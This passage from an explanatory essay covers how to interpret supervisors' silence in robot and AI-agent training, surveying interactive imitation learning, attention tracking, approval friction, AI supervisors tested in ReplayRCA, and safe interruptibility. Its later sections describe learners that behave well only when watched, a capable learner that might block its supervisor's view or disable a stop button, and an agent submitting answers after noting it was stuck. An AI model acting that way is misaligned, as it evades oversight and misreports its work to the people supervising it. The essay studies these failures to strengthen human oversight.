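| Clinical overrides (Singh and colleagues) | Clinicians of varying competence, and patients' outcomes | Competent clinicians' choices follow the true values | Uncritical acceptance, or a bias that experts share, shapes the recommendations |

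The methods that need only a log make the strongest assumptions about the supervisor, and an engineer can't check those assumptions from the log alone. One way to test them is to keep a small set of audited episodes out of training, have each method estimate how many faults they contain, and compare the estimates with the auditor's counts. If a method predicts two scratches in 100 silent runs and the auditor finds 28, its model of the supervisor is wrong, even if it predicts her interventions well.

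Correcting for missed faults also can't show which faultless behaviours the supervisor prefers. A learner needs another source for that, such as the prior policy RIFT relies on.

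## Can supervision be arranged so that silence means more?

An engineer can also change the supervision so that the log needs less correcting. The dishwasher's supervisor watches for an hour to act for two minutes. If the robot called her when it needed help, she could do something else until it called, then give it her full attention.

### Letting the learner ask

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, describe a robot that asks for help when a situation is unfamiliar or when it is likely to fail. To measure unfamiliarity, the system trains several policies on different random samples of the supervisor's actions and compares what they would do. If they disagree widely, her actions probably don't cover the situation. To measure risk, it estimates the robot's chance of finishing the task, counting later success for less:

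risk = 1 − estimated chance of success

The designer sets how often the robot should ask for help, such as in 1 percent of time steps. The robot then asks whenever either score is higher than in 99 percent of the situations it has met. The supervisor keeps control until the robot's choices are close to hers and its estimated risk is below the median.

In a simulation, a robot arm had to pick up a ring and place it over a peg. After training with ThriftyDAgger, it succeeded alone in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger, where the person decided when to step in. Without either the unfamiliarity score or the risk score, it succeeded in 49. On a real surgical robot routing a cable around pegs, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger in 10 of 15, too small a difference to show which method was better.

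When a robot requests help, its supervisor doesn't have to watch it constantly, but she won't necessarily spend less time controlling it. In the ring task, she took over 0.88 times per successful training attempt with ThriftyDAgger, which requests help, and 1.49 times with HG-DAgger, which doesn't. But she performed 43.6 actions per attempt with ThriftyDAgger and 20.3 with HG-DAgger. By these averages, ThriftyDAgger saves her effort only if switching control takes her longer than about 38 actions each time she takes over. This calculation leaves out the time she spends watching with HG-DAgger, which can be most of her work. When ten people each supervised three simulated robots, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with HG-DAgger, even though the people played a memory game between ThriftyDAgger's requests and watched continuously with HG-DAgger.

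A supervisor's silence carries no information while she is playing a memory game. ThriftyDAgger allows for this by training the policy only on her actions and using the robot's own steps only to estimate risk.

Later methods try to make requests less work for the supervisor or better timed. The robot in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) can ask a question in words, and it requests a physical takeover only when none of the actions it is considering would do the task. In simulation, its intervention rate was 0.058, compared with 0.20 for HG-DAgger, counting each question as one step of intervention.

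Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *TimelyDAgger* that the timing of the request affects what the robot learns. They had an expert take over a drawer task at six fixed points and trained on the same number of expert actions each time. The robot later succeeded 42 percent of the time when the expert had taken over immediately and 78 percent when the expert had waited until step 80. An early takeover uses expert actions on movements the robot already performs well.

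Their system adjusts when it asks the expert for help. If the expert begins by undoing the robot's last movement, the system asks sooner in future episodes. If the robot would have done much the same as the expert, it asks later. An episode without a request leaves the timing unchanged, so a robot that fails without asking doesn't learn from that failure to ask sooner. In most of the tests a program played the expert, so those tests don't show how well people respond to the requests.

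### When the learner is confidently wrong

A learner can ask only about problems it detects. *CalVLA* (2026) points out that a robot can keep issuing confident actions after missing a grasp, because imitating demonstrations doesn't explicitly teach it to predict whether it will succeed. ThriftyDAgger would miss scratched plates in a similar way. Its policies all learn from the same supervisor, so they may agree on a grip that scratches. Its risk score concerns only whether the plate ends up in the rack, which it does. If the policies agree, neither their disagreement score nor the risk score rises, so the robot never asks for help.

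Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, describe a case in a driving simulator where the car ahead suddenly turned right. The human supervisor thought an intervention was needed, but a measure of the learner's uncertainty gave no warning. The same measure triggered a request for help on a curve that a more proficient learner was handling well.

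Cai and colleagues' method, AIM, predicts whether the supervisor would intervene. It starts with some human-gated runs. In the situations where she took over, it scores her actions −1 and the learner's own actions +1 if they differ enough from hers. It then learns to predict this score and asks for help when the prediction is high. They report a 40 percent improvement over ThriftyDAgger in how much the supervisor has to take over and how efficiently the learner learns. But if she never objected to a type of mistake in the early runs, such as scratching an object, AIM has no examples that would teach it to ask about that mistake.

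Another remedy is to take the decision about when to call a teacher away from the learner. In *TILDE* (2026), a separate model watches the robot and calls in a teacher when it has seen no meaningful progress for a set time and predicts that the task isn't complete. This can catch a missed grasp however confident the robot is, but a robot that scratches plates while loading them quickly would still appear to be making progress.

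Language-model agents also fail to ask for information they need. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured essential facts in 300 programming and database tasks. One task was to find the number of "quick pit stops", with no definition of quick. The agents could ask a simulated colleague who knew the missing facts. Four leading models from early 2026 solved 75 to 89 percent of the tasks within three tries when they had all the facts, but 4 to 24 percent when they had to ask for some of them.

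The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing and worked confidently from wrong assumptions. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed more often but didn't always act on it. In 45 percent of one class of failures, it wrote that it was stuck but submitted its answer anyway. The benchmark exaggerates how often this would happen at work, because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that agents could almost never solve by guessing. Even so, a supervisor who waits for an agent to ask can't assume from its silence that nothing is wrong.

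Training can teach a model to ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues gave a smaller model a reward of 0.3 for each question about a missing fact and −0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. Under that rule, a question is worth asking if it has more than a 25 percent chance of being relevant. The model also earned a bonus for the share of missing facts it uncovered. Training on database tasks also improved its questions in programming tasks, and training on programming tasks improved its questions in database tasks. However, the method needs a list of the missing facts, which a real project doesn't have.

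### Recording whether anyone was watching

Suppose a camera shows that the dishwasher's supervisor faced the robot for 40 of the 58 silent minutes. A training procedure can then treat 24,000 of the robot's choices as watched and the other 10,800 as unknown, instead of counting all 34,800 as approved. The procedure still needs a detection rate for the watched choices, because she can face the robot and miss a scratch.

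A robot can also use its supervisor's attention while it works. In *Policy Shaping With Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration*, Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz (2018) programmed a learner to favour informative actions when a person was paying attention and previously praised actions when nobody was. It learned faster than a version that ignored attention, and it behaved more safely while unattended. In *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping*, Kessler Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues (2019) let the robot ask for attention when it most needed feedback. In a study, human teachers completed 77.5 percent more of their own work, and the robot performed no worse despite receiving 48.5 percent less feedback.

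But a robot that can detect when nobody is watching could learn to behave well only in front of its supervisor. If training penalises interventions, the robot receives no penalty for scratching plates while she reads her phone. An engineer can make this harder by logging the attention record without giving it to the policy as an input, though the robot then can't time its experiments for when she is watching.

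A finer record would show what she had looked at, as well as when. In *Intelligent support for Human Oversight*, Klößner, Belo and colleagues (2026) simulate a person supervising four delivery drones with eight readings each. Their system tracks the last value she saw for each reading and learns to highlight the readings where that value is out of date. It gives a rotor's status 100 times the weight of the distance to the destination. Each highlight carries a penalty, so that the system doesn't flood her with alerts. In training, the same record could show that her silence about a failed rotor meant nothing because she hadn't looked at that reading since the rotor failed. The system has so far been tested only with simulated users, and it sometimes gave no alert when one would probably have helped.

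### Slowing decisions down

Supervisors often fail to object because they are rushed, so designers can give them more time or make them use it. Before starting a correction, the operators in *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) can return a robot to any point in the previous five seconds. The point an operator chooses also indicates roughly when things went wrong, and a training procedure could use it in place of a fixed window. But this returns only the robot to its earlier state, so it can't undo damage such as a broken glass.

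Mitchell and colleagues list proposals for making people think before they agree to an approval prompt. A tool could ask the user to record her own decision before she sees the agent's recommendation, or to state the assumption her approval rests on. It could also group related changes for her to review together. Trials of similar measures have had mixed results.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises several of those trials. Making people commit to a judgement before they saw an AI system's recommendation reduced automation bias more reliably than showing them explanations. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. But in a study of 373 people making decisions about violence risk in psychiatry, three measures designed to force reflection failed to reduce bias, especially among people who don't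 enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites a finding that people often considered the most effective measures frustrating or cumbersome. The finding that committing first works better than explanations came from one-off decisions, so it doesn't show whether people would still stop to think when prompted dozens of times a day.

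Friction is practical if designers keep it for consequential actions. In the earlier example of an agent that makes 50 deletions and 950 edits, writing a 30-second reason for each deletion would take 25 minutes, while doing so for every action would take more than eight hours. A reason that names the file and explains why nobody needs it is better evidence of approval than a click, but "looks fine" pasted fifty times is not. More time also doesn't help someone who doesn't know what to look for, as with the programmers who tested their code and still missed its hidden defects.

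Reviewing changes in batches reduces interruptions but makes each approval harder to interpret. If a user approves 20 edits with one click, the log doesn't show which ones she read. To solve this, she would have to be able to accept or reject each edit separately, and training would have to treat her opinion of any edit she didn't open as unknown.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose breaks and rotating people between tasks, which should help with fading concentration. If the engineer assigns supervisors to shifts at random, she can also compare how often they catch faults. Suppose one supervisor intervenes over scratches in 3 percent of runs and another in 12 percent, with the same robot and no false alarms. The second catches four times as many scratches as the first. Since nobody can catch more than 100 percent, the first supervisor's detection rate is at most 25 percent. The engineer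 learns this without planting a fault or auditing a run. She learns nothing about faults that both supervisors miss, and each handover takes time because the new supervisor has to learn what the robot has been doing.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to interpret the system's output, override it and stay alert to automation bias. Awareness alone is a weak safeguard, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions don't prevent that bias. A company could tell its reviewers about automation bias and still not know how many faults they miss.

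### Letting AI systems watch first

An AI supervisor can examine every action without getting bored. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, October 2026) tested five models in this role. The agents they supervised did simulated office work for an online shop, such as working out refunds and applying product recalls. Before each irreversible action, the supervisor saw the run so far and could let the action proceed or replace it. It could intervene once per run, and it wasn't told whether the run was heading for failure.

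Of the 87 runs, 62 were failures that the agent tended to repeat and 25 were successes. To score an intervention, Canale and Soulis restored the run to the moment before it. They let the agent continue five times from the supervisor's action and five times from its own, then compared the success rates. Their net score, called net damage prevented, is the average improvement across all runs, in percentage points, minus 5 points for each intervention.

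| Supervisor | Net damage prevented | Failing runs with an intervention | Improvement in failing runs | False alarms in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 29.1 | 59 of 62 | 45.5 | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27.5 | 62 of 62 | 43.5 | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 21.7 | 61 of 62 | 35.5 | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19.7 | 62 of 62 | 32.9 | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.1 | 62 of 62 | 30.6 | 3 of 25 |

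Only three of the ten pairwise differences between models are statistically significant, and the difference between the top two isn't one of them. All five models intervened in nearly every failing run, yet they raised the success rate by less than half. Many interventions therefore came at the wrong moment or replaced the action with one that didn't help.

The supervisors might have done well by recognising which agent they were watching, because every failing run came from one of three weaker agents, while 18 of the 25 successes came from a stronger one, Qwen 3.8 Flash. A supervisor that distrusted the weaker agents' style would raise most of its false alarms when those agents were succeeding. Canale and Soulis added six more successes by weaker agents, which four of the supervisors watched, and found that false alarms were less common with the weaker agents (5 of 59 cases, or 8 percent)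 than with Qwen (16 of 90, or 18 percent). The ranking also stayed the same without the Qwen runs. A stricter test would use equal numbers of successes and failures from each agent.

Models that were good at explaining failures weren't always as good at preventing them. When GPT-6.1 Sol saw an entire failed run and knew that it had failed, its correction raised the success rate by 45.2 points, compared with 30.6 when it watched live. The other three models that took both tests showed no clear gap. A company should therefore choose an AI supervisor by how well it intervenes during runs rather than how well it diagnoses them afterwards.

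These results give a rough estimate of how strongly an AI supervisor's silence indicates success. Gemini stayed silent throughout 3 of 62 failing runs and 23 of 25 successful ones, so its silence lowers the estimated odds that a run failed by a factor of about 19. This figure probably overstates the evidence that silence provides about a single action, because any intervention in a failing run counts as a catch, even if Gemini replaced a harmless email and missed the incorrect refund.

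With a better agent, a larger share of interruptions would also be false alarms. If only 20 of 1,000 runs were failing, Gemini would interrupt about 78 good runs to catch 19 bad ones, and GPT-6 Luna would interrupt about 314 good runs to catch 20. Interrupting good runs did little harm in the experiment, since the agents usually finished the task anyway.

To interpret an AI supervisor's silence, an engineer has to measure how often the supervisor catches each kind of fault, just as with a human supervisor. A rate measured on refunds doesn't carry over to deleted files. The miss rate of Claude Code's classifier, for example, varied considerably between sets of test faults. The engineer also has to measure again when either the supervisor or the model it supervises changes.

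When an AI supervisor checks actions first, the human supervisor sees only what it passes on. Her silence about everything else carries no information unless she also receives a random sample of the actions it let through. Reducing the AI supervisor's checks to save money raises the familiar problem of relaxing after a clean record. *FastHarness* (2026) describes a scheduler that uses the outcomes of past reviews to decide how often a model should review a robot at each stage of a task. The scheduler keeps evidence of earlier failures even after it returns to the ordinary schedule, so a few good runs don't erase it.

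### When the learner avoids being stopped

Closer supervision can produce more interventions. If training penalises interventions, the learner then has more reason to avoid them, which it can do without behaving well. The spacecraft that never landed and the coding agent that put off risky edits avoided them in ways that did limited harm, but a more capable learner might block the supervisor's view or disable the stop button.

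The problem can arise even without a penalty. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns more for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting boxes indoors. When it rains, a person has to switch the robot off and bring it inside. Suppose carrying earns 10, sorting earns 6, and it rains half the time. The interruptions cut the average reward for going outside to 5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though the person only wanted to keep it dry.

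Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if interruptions don't change what it eventually learns to do when left alone. They prove that Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, has this property under suitable conditions. It values an action by the immediate reward plus the value of the best action available next, even if an interruption keeps the learner from taking that next action. In the example, it would go on valuing the trip outside at 10. A related algorithm, Sarsa, uses the next action the learner actually takes, so interruptions affect the values it learns, but a small change to the algorithm corrects this. The guarantee applies to long-run behaviour and requires that interruptions leave the learner enough chances to explore. It also doesn't protect a learner whose reward includes a penalty for being stopped, as RLIF's does.

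A learner that is indifferent to being stopped has no reason to resist, but it also learns nothing about its supervisor's wishes from being stopped or left alone. A designer could provide an emergency stop that training ignores and a separate control for corrections, which training uses. The supervisor would then have to choose between them in a hurry, and whenever she pressed the emergency stop because of a fault, the learner would not learn that she had objected.
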